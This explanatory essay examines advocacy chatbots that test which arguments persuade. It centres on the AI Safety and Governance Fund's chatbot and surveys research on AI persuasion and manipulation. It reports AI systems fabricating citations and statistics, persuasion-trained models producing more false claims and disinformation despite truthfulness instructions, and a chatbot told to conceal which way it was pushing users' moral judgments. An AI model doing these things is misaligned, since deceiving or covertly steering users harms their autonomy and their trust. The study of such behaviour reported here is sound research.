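# The Ethics of Advocacy Chatbots That Test Which Arguments Persuade

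## Cause chatbots and how their arguments are tested

A cause chatbot is a conversational AI system that an advocacy group runs to win people over to its position. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction through AI, runs one. Visitors type in their doubts about the danger, and the chatbot answers with arguments for taking it seriously. The Fund also collects data from these conversations to learn which arguments work on which kinds of people. Campaigners have long kept the slogans that drew a crowd and dropped the rest, but a chatbot gives them far more information because it records people's objections and the answers that followed. It also lets them test several versions of the same argument at once. People, including some within the AI safety movement, disagree about whether this produces better explanations or only more effective pressure.

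### The Fund's chatbot

Mikhail Samin runs the Fund, which is a 501(c)(4) organization. This is the American tax category for social welfare groups, which may lobby far more freely than charities. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a fundraising page that the Fund shares with a group called AIGSI, describes a plan to convince both the general public and decision-makers, who can press for treaties and laws. The methods it lists include "automating persuasion on the threat". According to the page, nobody draws a salary, including the people who work full time, and donations go to advertisements, the running costs of language models and copies of a book for influential readers. Nobody's pay therefore rises with the number of people convinced, but there is still a financial incentive to convince people, since the same page uses the chatbot's results to ask for donations.

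The Fund began with advertisements, mostly on Reddit, where readers can comment on ads and vote them up or down. The ads gave short explanations, such as that a modern AI system consists of trillions of numbers that a computer found and that no person designed or understands. Another was that developers know how to make a system better at reaching goals but not how to choose the goals. AIGSI and AISGF report that about 5 percent of people who saw their long ads clicked on them, against a Reddit benchmark of 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and that three quarters of the votes were upvotes. Clicks and votes show interest, but the team wanted more than interest. They reasoned that a conversation could be tailored to each person, would convince more people, and would yield better data.

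Samin (2025) announced the chatbot in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, posted in October 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety researchers read. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for bringing someone to believe in existential risk, here the risk that AI ends humanity.) He had spent a lot of time talking to strangers about AI, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, and had learned to look for the gap between what a person already knew and what they would need to know to share his worry, which he could usually identify from their questions. The chatbot is an attempt to automate this approach.

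The chatbot is a language model that takes in some 290,000 tokens of material on AI safety before it answers. Tokens are fragments of words, and 290,000 of them come to roughly 200,000 English words. Samin says the material is meant to help the model understand what generates the arguments, so that it can answer unanticipated objections instead of giving stock replies. In the announcement, he estimated that about a third of the chatbot's responses were "basically perfect."

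The site asks for the visitor's age and profession before it gives a first answer. The team says this lets the chatbot tailor its explanation to the person, so that a nurse and a programmer get different illustrations. It also lets the team learn what questions people of various backgrounds ask and how they respond to different framings and arguments. AIGSI and AISGF likewise tell donors that they collect data on "what arguments tend to work better than others for various demographics." In the discussion on LessWrong, the team said that once someone is reading the chatbot's reply, the team is slightly more interested in what convinces them than in what they are curious about.

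The Fund's staff have committed in writing to arguing honestly. The Fund's home page, *AI could end humanity*, promises "rigorous arguments in plain English," and in the forum discussion the team said it had worked hard to ensure that the chatbot makes only correct and valid arguments and does not mislead. A month after the launch, Samin published advice for human advocates, *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat from AI* (2025). He tells them to use valid arguments and real facts, admit when they are unsure, retract anything that turns out not to be quite accurate, and check that a perfect comeback is true before using it. His reasons are partly strategic. He writes that opponents have more money to spend on misleading arguments, so his side would lose if both sides used them.

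In the same advice, Samin asks the advocate to presume that the other person is smart and disagrees because some fact or step of reasoning hasn't reached them yet. This assumption matters for everything the chatbot does. It is a reasonable courtesy, but as an explanation of disagreement it doesn't obviously allow for listeners who know the facts and weigh them differently, or for listeners who are right.

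### What users made of it

Several early users noticed this gap, though none described it in those terms. One wrote on LessWrong that the site felt like an attempt to convince them of something, which put them on guard. They suggested borrowing from motivational interviewing, a counseling technique in which the interviewer draws out what a person already believes before questioning it. Another user tried to persuade the chatbot of a slightly milder position than its own, arguing that humanity is playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded and should stop. The chatbot kept insisting that all six were loaded, as if the user didn't already agree that humanity should stop.

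A third commenter, who works on a rival chatbot at AISafety.info, thought the Fund's system explained things skillfully but did not write as if it were trying to understand what people told it. The commenter sympathized, saying that language models are hard to steer toward anything like curiosity. Developers who try often get sycophancy instead, meaning replies that agree with whatever the user seems to think. If they push the other way, the model sticks rigidly to the view in its instructions. The Fund's team replied that their chatbot does well at drawing out people's real beliefs, but conceded that it sometimes becomes sycophantic in long conversations.

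The team rejected a suggestion that the chatbot open more warmly, with a line like "I care about your opinion, please share," saying it would be misleading. They seem right, and deserve credit, because the chatbot exists to persuade and a show of open-minded interest would disguise that. But their answer doesn't resolve the complaint. The commenters mostly wanted a chatbot that takes in what the user says, and a developer could try to build that without misleading anyone.

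Objections on the Effective Altruism Forum were about whether the chatbot told the truth. A user named titotal posted part of a conversation in which the chatbot had cited a paper for a figure of 69 percent. titotal reported that the paper contained neither the figure nor the passage the chatbot quoted, and that every link in the extract was dead, and called it "a lying propaganda bot." Samin acknowledged that the chatbot invents links, as a note at the bottom of the page says, and that it had made up a number resembling real survey results. He denied that it invents facts to suit its side, pointing out that in the same conversation it had said surveys do not show an overwhelming majority of machine learning researchers assigning high or even moderate odds to extinction. When titotal asked why anyone should trust the chatbot over the 95 percent of experts who disagree with it, the reply was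 that most of those experts haven't studied the core arguments, and that a person should look at the arguments rather than the number of experts on each side.

Some weeks later, a user named astaroth replied to Samin that propaganda, in its neutral sense, is any communication whose main purpose is to influence opinion, so a system can produce it without lying. Astaroth added that titotal had never suggested that someone programmed the chatbot to fabricate numbers, only that it fabricates them. Samin has a fair case that the extract was unrepresentative, since he says most conversations concern the arguments and not the surveys. But it makes little difference to the person who reads an invented statistic whether anyone intended it.

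Ian Turner asked whether the method depends on being right, or whether someone could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines in the same way. Samin answered that it does depend on being right, since the chatbot succeeds by giving valid arguments about what is true. He added that a changed prompt might be able to argue for anything, which is why he shares it only with a few allied organizations. These claims are in tension. An altered prompt should pose no great danger if the method works only for true conclusions. If it is dangerous, the chatbot's success at convincing people is weak evidence that its conclusions are true.

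### A chatbot that cites, and chatbots for other causes

AISafety.info, a project of specialists and volunteers who worry about much the same risks, took a different approach with its chatbot, Stampy. In the launch announcement, *AI Safety Chatbot*, the team said its overall objective was to help people understand AI safety issues better, whether they are newcomers or engineers getting up to speed. That statement of purpose does not mention convincing people.

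AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the software searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts for passages relevant to a question. It then has a language model summarize those passages and displays the summary with links to the originals. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Stampy can still make things up, as the team warns, but a reader who doubts an answer can open the source and compare. The links that the Fund's chatbot wrote for titotal led nowhere, whereas a system that has just retrieved a document can give its real address. According to *AI Safety Chatbot*, the developers also recommend follow-up questions that people have answered by hand, and they put human answers on a different background color so that readers can tell them apart from generated ones.

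The Fund shared the details of its setup with AISafety.info but concluded that the setup was a poor match for that project, which wants answers that link to sources, while the Fund wants answers that persuade and can respond to a wide range of views. The Fund's team also thinks that some of its chatbot's answers are better than the human-written ones on AISafety.info, particularly for unusual questions. They may well be right, since a summary of existing articles can only be as responsive as the articles are.

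A chatbot can cite its sources and still be one-sided. The people who curate Stampy's collection draw on the literature of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of that literature is by people who think the danger is real. The links help visitors catch mistakes, but a visitor who checks every link and finds the summary accurate may still meet few of the best opposing arguments.

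Groups with other causes have built similar tools, including several in animal advocacy. In November 2024 the charity World Animal Protection introduced Cultivator, a chatbot about cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughter. Biofuels Digest's *World Animal Protection launches AI-Powered cultivated meat chatbot* (2024) describes its purpose as raising "awareness and acceptance" of the product by answering questions. These are different goals, since a person can learn about cultivated meat from the chatbot and still decide against eating it, in which case it has raised awareness but not acceptance.

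Senti is an assistant for questions about animal ethics, the suffering of wild animals, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Animal Ethics' *Introducing Senti* argues that even people who sympathize with animals often don't know the basic concepts and arguments, and says that advocates can use AI to amplify their message. PETA, the animal rights organization, aims its system at people who have already joined. PETA's *It's AutoRabbit!* (2025) introduces a "Virtual Engagement Officer" that sends supporters personalized emails and text messages with campaign news, vegan recipes and answers to their questions. Whatever standard applies to the Fund should also apply to these groups. The AI safety chatbot gets more attention here because its makers have been unusually open, in public and under questioning, about what they hope to learn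 from the people who talk to it.

### The testing loop

Companies that sell things online have a routine for finding out which of two web pages sells more, and an advocacy group can apply it to arguments with few changes. The core of it is the A/B test, a trial that assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. As a loop it runs like this:

1. The group writes two variants. On a leaflet a variant is a fixed text. In a chatbot it is more often a difference in the standing instructions, for instance whether to bring up disagreement among experts. Two users on the same variant will still read different words, so the test compares two ways of arguing.
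2. Software assigns each new user to a variant at random and keeps returning visitors on the variant they started with. Random assignment makes the two sets of users alike, on average, in age, politics, prior beliefs and everything else, including traits nobody thought to record.
3. The group measures an outcome that it chose beforehand. The change it counts as success is a conversion: a new belief, say, or a signature or a donation. The conversion rate is the share of users who show that change. The count has to include people who quit halfway, or else a variant that drives skeptics away would look better than it is.
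4. The group compares the two rates and keeps the variant with the higher one, provided that the gap is larger than chance would readily produce.
5. It writes a new challenger to the winner and starts again.

Small gains compound. If each round raised the conversion rate by a twentieth of its current value, twenty rounds would take a rate of 10 percent to about 27 percent. Real gains will be more irregular and will eventually run out, but compounding is why people bother with differences that seem trivial in a single round. The group also doesn't need to understand why a variant won before moving on to the next round.

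The Fund's accounts of its work cover some of these steps. The team writes messages, shows them to narrow audiences, compares what people do next and revises. The Fund does not report assigning chatbot users at random to competing versions, and the only outcome it reports for the chatbot is a rating that users give after a reply. For the advertisements, Samin has noted that the platform's algorithm decides who sees what, and not at random. The people who saw one ad may therefore have already differed from the people who saw another, and a difference in clicks can reflect that. The Fund collects data on persuasion and learns from it, but its accounts do not show that it runs randomized experiments on its users.

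The team argues for testing arguments on narrow groups by comparing it to training neural networks. A developer who sees the error on each example knows what to fix, but one who sees only the average error over a huge batch knows only whether things got better or worse overall. Likewise, a campaign that sees only the public's average response learns little per trial, even if it ultimately wants to reach the whole public. This explains the questions about age and profession. The argument is reasonable, but narrow targeting has a drawback in sample size.

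### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose an AI safety organization tries two variants of its chatbot on 2,000 users.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Explains why an AI might acquire unintended goals, and says that experts disagree about the odds | Gives the same explanation, leaves out the disagreement, and adds an appeal to the reader's children |
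| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversions | 280 | 340 |
| Conversion rate | 28% | 34% |

B leads by 6 percentage points. If the two variants were equally convincing, a gap this large in either direction would turn up in about 4 of every 1,000 such tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for B's advantage is 2 to 10 points. Under the rules of the loop, the organization drops A and keeps B.

The organization can't tell from this result why B won, because B differs from A in two ways. Leaving out the sentence about experts may explain the whole difference, or mentioning children may, or each may have helped a little. To find out, the organization would need to test four variants, covering every combination of the two changes. The test is even less informative about smaller groups. If the users are split evenly into ten groups by age and profession, each group has 100 people per variant. The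 margin of error on the gap within one group is then about 13 points either way, more than twice the 6-point difference. If an organization picked a favorite variant for each profession on this evidence, its choices would mostly reflect chance.

To decide whether it may use B, the organization needs some terms from ethics as well as this arithmetic, and those terms are less standard than they sound. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, defines persuasion as a model's capability to "directly convince users to adopt beliefs or take actions." The researcher treats deception, which means deliberately and strategically misinforming a user, as a separate capability. By this definition, A and B both persuade, and persuasion is neither good nor bad in itself. Rational persuasion is the narrower notion of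 influencing people by giving them honest reasons that they can assess for themselves.

Manipulation is influence that fails to respect a person's capacity to judge reasons, though philosophers disagree about what the failure is. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, identifies it as exploiting weaknesses in how people form judgments. On this account, persuasion can work through reasons that someone consciously evaluates, while manipulation often works covertly, either by hiding the influencer's aims or by using emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to bypass deliberate thought. The paper gives emotional framing as an example, because it can move people by something other than the merits of the argument. The appeal to children in B is therefore suspect, but it isn't necessarily manipulative, because a real danger to one's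 children is also a reason.

People who worry about manipulation are usually worried about autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning. Someone who puts autonomy first will ask how B affected the thinking of the extra 60 people, and will care about the missing sentence even if every one of them is later glad to have been convinced. A consequentialist, who judges acts or rules right or wrong by their results, will ask what those 60 people go on to believe and do, whether the danger is as great as the chatbot claimed, and what happens to the organization's credibility if they find out about the omission.

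## What selecting for persuasion favors

A group that keeps whichever version of its chatbot converts more people also keeps everything else about that version. In the invented example, the winning version left out the sentence about expert disagreement, so the group kept that omission too. Experiments can show which other traits winning versions usually have. The largest so far come from one circle of researchers, including Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, who has led three sets of experiments since late 2024 with close to 100,000 participants in all. These experiments used British policy questions and charitable causes, so applying the results to arguments about human extinction takes some guesswork.

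### Picking the best of twelve replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for up to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the gap, in percentage points, between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

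To make some of the models more persuasive, the team used a reward model, a second language model that scores what the first one writes. They trained a copy of GPT-4o for this role on 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot had tried to persuade someone, teaching it to predict from the conversation up to any given point how far the person's opinion would move. Each time a new participant sent a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. In an average conversation of seven turns, the participant read seven of at least 84 drafts.

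A reward model extends the testing loop to every message by using data from past users, whereas an A/B test needs data from hundreds of users just to compare two ways of arguing. The model outputs a score without an explanation, so the people running it may never learn why the chosen replies scored highest. The Fund collects some of the data needed to train such a model, namely users' ratings of its chatbot's replies, but does not report training one.

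Selecting among drafts for persuasiveness helped weaker models most. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 2.3 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points for two versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, but only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. They suspect that a commercial model's drafts are too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

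On the Llama models, the same selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The team had a language model with web search rate every checkable claim, and in a sample its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The reward model's training target was opinion change and did not include accuracy.

A loss of 2.2 points is small, and a different training method made the models more accurate. When the team trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, but the models became no more persuasive. Learning from successful persuaders therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot less accurate, though in these experiments accuracy fell when training made the models more persuasive.

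### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. These included storytelling, appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views before offering any arguments. An instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and the moral appeals did worse than the bare instruction.

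Some users of the Fund's chatbot wanted it to listen more, and one recommended motivational interviewing, which has much in common with deep canvassing. On this evidence, a loop that scores changes of opinion would select against listening, at least when a language model does it.

The most persuasive versions had a high claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested.

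Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they made more claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Telling it to use facts therefore led it to make more false claims per conversation.

The team picked out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions and training should have been the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent across all conditions. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims and about fifteen accurate ones in a highly persuasive conversation, compared with about one inaccurate claim and fewer than five accurate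 ones in an average conversation.

### What tailoring adds

The Fund's chatbot tailors its answers to a visitor's age and profession. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to tailor. They gave the chatbot the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such details, and gave the reward model a fuller profile with age, gender, education, party and trust in AI. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

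In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found that in the United States, messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the British experiments a conversation moved people about 3 points further than a 200-word message did.

A chatbot responds to whatever the person types, even without a profile, so these results don't count against the Fund's idea that a conversation can address an individual's doubts. But they suggest that a form asking who the person is adds little to what the chatbot can learn from the person's own questions. The British team didn't list profession among the details, so profession might matter more than the rest, but the Fund would need a randomized test to show that.

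### What accuracy would cost

The evidence mostly suggests that falsehoods are not what makes the most persuasive chatbots persuasive. If they were, a group would have to choose between honesty and success. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test of outright lying, since the instruction changed the model's accuracy so little. But across all their conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion once the team took the total number of claims into account. Inaccuracy looked like a by-product of saying more. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own account of the study, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and start producing weaker material.

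Removing false claims can make a chatbot less persuasive even when those claims are a by-product. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, deleting a false claim reduces persuasion as much as deleting a true one, unless the chatbot replaces it with another true claim. By a rough estimate from the figures above, removing six or seven claims at 0.3 points each would lower the chatbot's effect from 15.9 points to about 14, still well above the average of 9.4.

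Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to directly testing how requiring truthfulness affects persuasion. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. With no instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. In a further experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, a difference from the earlier 12.9 that could easily be chance, but it raised belief by only 4.6 when it argued for them. The increase was smaller partly because in some conversations the chatbot never really argued for the theory, and often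 ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts.

So telling the chatbot to be accurate did little to reduce its persuasiveness when the facts supported its side, but reduced it a lot when they didn't. This bears on Ian Turner's question to Samin about whether automated persuasion depends on being right. Without the instruction it didn't, since GPT-4o was about equally persuasive on either side. With the instruction, persuasion depended considerably on being right, though the chatbot could still mislead people somewhat with mostly true claims. A group could run the same comparison on its own chatbot. If the chatbot loses most of its effect when told to be accurate, the group has some reason to doubt its case. Passing the test would be weaker evidence about AI risk than about a conspiracy theory, because a fact-checker can't look up whether AI will cause human extinction.

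An instruction to be truthful may also become less effective once a group starts training its chatbot on results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users played by another language model. Misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content increased in nine out of ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the election task, one training method raised a Llama model's win rate against its untrained version to about 55 percent, while the share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. On social media, though, the trained Llama model won more often and produced less disinformation. Training to persuade therefore tends to make a model less truthful but doesn't always do so, and a group can check whether this happens with its own chatbot.

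How often a chatbot makes false claims also depends on the underlying model. When Costello and colleagues gave four leading models permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories, 3.6 percent of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 88.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead.

These experiments suggest that a group could keep its chatbot accurate with only a modest loss of persuasiveness if it measured accuracy in every round of testing. With a reward model, for instance, a fact-checking system could discard inaccurate drafts before the reward model ranked the rest. Hackenburg's team did not test that combination, so its effect on persuasiveness is unknown.

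### Selecting for signatures

Many groups want their users to act as well as change their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured signatures and donations alongside attitudes in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, chatbots argued for real petitions from organizations such as Compassion in World Farming and the Electoral Reform Society. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants who had the persuasive conversations also gave the organization about 8 pence more from a bonus they had received.

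The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, these correlations are imprecise, and even the first is compatible with a true value of about 0.5. The strategy of supplying facts about the issue provides clearer evidence. It was the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the weakest at producing signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points.

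The strategy that raised signatures most, by 23.7 points, let the chatbot combine all the others as it saw fit. Helping the person plan when and how to act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and leading the person through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised them by 20.6. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

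A group that scores arguments by how much they change opinions will therefore tend to select for dense factual argument that persuades unconvinced people. If it scores them by signatures, it will tend to select for whatever gets sympathetic people to act, and its conversion rate could rise without anyone changing their mind. In both experiments, versions that people said taught them more changed attitudes more but did not win more signatures.

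The loop would make less difference in the second case, because the strategies differed little in their effect on action. Each had about 1,000 participants, so the gap between any two has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, and the top two were 2.5 points apart. If about half of users sign, a group would need some 6,000 users per variant to detect a gap that size reliably. A group that stuck to facts about the issue would still get about two-thirds of the effect of the best strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all.

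### Debaters, canvassers and undetected errors

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Everyone argued by text. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

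| Persuaders | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Coached debaters still trailed the AI, but its lead vanished when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and messages of about 55 words, instead of nearly 300. Its claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12. Because length, speed and claim density all changed at once, the result doesn't show that claim density was the cause, but it fits the pattern in the earlier experiments.

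AI systems also raised more money than canvassers did. Participants who talked with an AI system gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had a neutral chat. Those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more than the neutral group, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

The most troubling result for a group that tests arguments is that participants could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the correlation between those ratings and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

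A group therefore gets almost no warning from users' reactions when its chatbot is wrong. A false statistic is unlikely to lower the conversion rate and may not lower the user's rating of the reply. titotal opened the paper the Fund's chatbot had cited and found that the chatbot had invented a figure, but few users will check the source. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy these systems.

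### Ten months later

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The 2026 team surveyed 2,782 people from the opinion experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The team had not committed in advance to an analysis for this follow-up, but the decline is far too large for that to matter much.

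A score taken at the end of a chat can thus overstate the lasting change of opinion about sevenfold. It might still correctly indicate which option has the larger lasting effect, since the AI systems stayed ahead of the humans. But that result does not establish whether one variant of a chatbot would stay ahead of another, which a group could learn only by contacting its own users again.

It matters less that a persuasive effect fades if a group counts signatures or donations, because the group keeps what it collected while the effect was strongest. When the researchers gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on giving. A group that scores arguments by immediate action cannot tell whether they produced a lasting commitment or the request was just well timed.

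### How far a paid survey resembles a campaign

All of these participants had signed up for paid studies, at around £12 an hour in the 2026 experiments, so they had a reason to stay and read long replies. The median conversation in the 2026 opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes. Visitors to a cause chatbot can close the page whenever they like. They have also chosen to come, so they may be more curious than survey participants, or more settled in their views.

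Limited reach also shrinks the overall effect. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the influence of digital content depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is per person. If everyone who clicked on the Fund's long advertisements, roughly 5 percent of those who saw them, had a full conversation and moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among all who saw the ads would be about 0.6 points, and perhaps 0.1 after some months.

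In a real campaign, opponents can respond. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT corrected Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party cut the persuasive effect by 28 percent. Exposing a chatbot's errors may reduce its influence even more. When Costello and colleagues had a chatbot correct the false claims that participants had just heard in favor of a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. A group whose chatbot invents evidence risks the same reversal if an opponent corrects those claims for its users.

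These differences affect which variants win as well as how large the effects are. Paid participants read replies of nearly 300 words packed with claims and were persuaded by them. Unpaid visitors might leave, so a live test could favor shorter and less dense answers, or more entertaining ones.

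## Accounts of manipulation applied to a tested argument

Experiments can show which version of an argument persuades the most people, but not whether it manipulates them. That depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers think it is always wrong. An interrogator may well be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A group with a manipulative chatbot might therefore argue that the results excuse the manipulation, but the group first has to know whether its chatbot is manipulative.

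The accounts can be applied to the invented test, in which the winning variant, B, left out A's sentence about expert disagreement and added an appeal to the reader's children.

### Bypassing reason

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities, which are the capacities to assess beliefs, revise them in light of new information, and act on one's judgment of what there is most reason to do. The view works best for cases in which reasoning plays no part. For example, if subliminal advertising worked as well as popular stories claim, a hidden message could make people buy a drink without entering their deliberations, and nearly everyone would call that manipulation.

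A chatbot that argues can hardly bypass reason in this way, since its arguments have no effect on users who don't read and understand them. But it could still subvert users' reasoning. In one of Gorin's examples, officials want a law that will strengthen their hold on power, so they first frighten the public through a compliant press. Frightened citizens still think about the law, but they give too much weight to anything that promises safety.

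It is hard to say which influences subvert reason. If every nonrational influence does, then graphic smoking warnings and a good suit at a job interview do too, though few people would call them manipulative. A defender of the account could count some emotional appeals as rational, but would then need a way to tell which ones, which the account was supposed to provide.

Gorin also thinks the view misses cases in which the target reasons well. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he gives her only sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She had good reason to trust him, and everything he told her was true. Gorin still finds it plausible that he was manipulating her the whole time.

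### Trickery and pressure

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Robert Noggle (2021) instead defines manipulation as an attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an excessive emotion or an irrational desire. In earlier work he included faulty attention, such as dwelling on something that matters little to the choice being made. Shakespeare's Iago fits the definition because he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion.

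Defenders of this account disagree about whether to judge what is faulty by the manipulator's own standards or by objective ones. The choice matters for a group that warns of extinction. If its staff are terrified for their own children, by their own standards they aren't trying to cause excessive fear when they frighten a parent. A critic who applies objective standards and thinks the danger is tiny will call the fear excessive whatever the staff believe. The staff and the critic could agree about what the message says and still disagree about whether it is manipulative, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

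Noggle sees a further problem with using the manipulator's standards in politics, where dozens of people may work on a single advertisement. Testing arguments makes this problem worse, since the person who wrote a line about children may have thought it unfair, while the colleague who read the test results thought it was fair.

Defining manipulation as trickery also seems to leave out nagging and peer pressure. A child who nags for ice cream isn't hiding anything or creating a false belief. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation, or at least one kind of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example in 1986. A patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course takes it anyway, because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced the patient. But pressure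 can't account for all manipulation, because Iago exerts hardly any.

A chatbot puts little pressure on a visitor who can close the page at any time. One strategy that did well at producing signatures in the British experiments was to lead people through increasingly specific commitments. This comes closer to pressure, since backing out may become more awkward with each step.

In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure with a single account of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this view, a person who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also published a book on manipulation in 2025, doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. He proposes a legal right against certain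 forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for this.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of how someone is influencing them and couldn't easily become aware of it. Framing effects are an example. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survive than when told that 10 percent die, and few would notice that the wording had affected their choice.

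*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a chatbot influencing moral judgments in a similar way. In the experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral dialogue coach and barred it from ever revealing which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot chatted about topics such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

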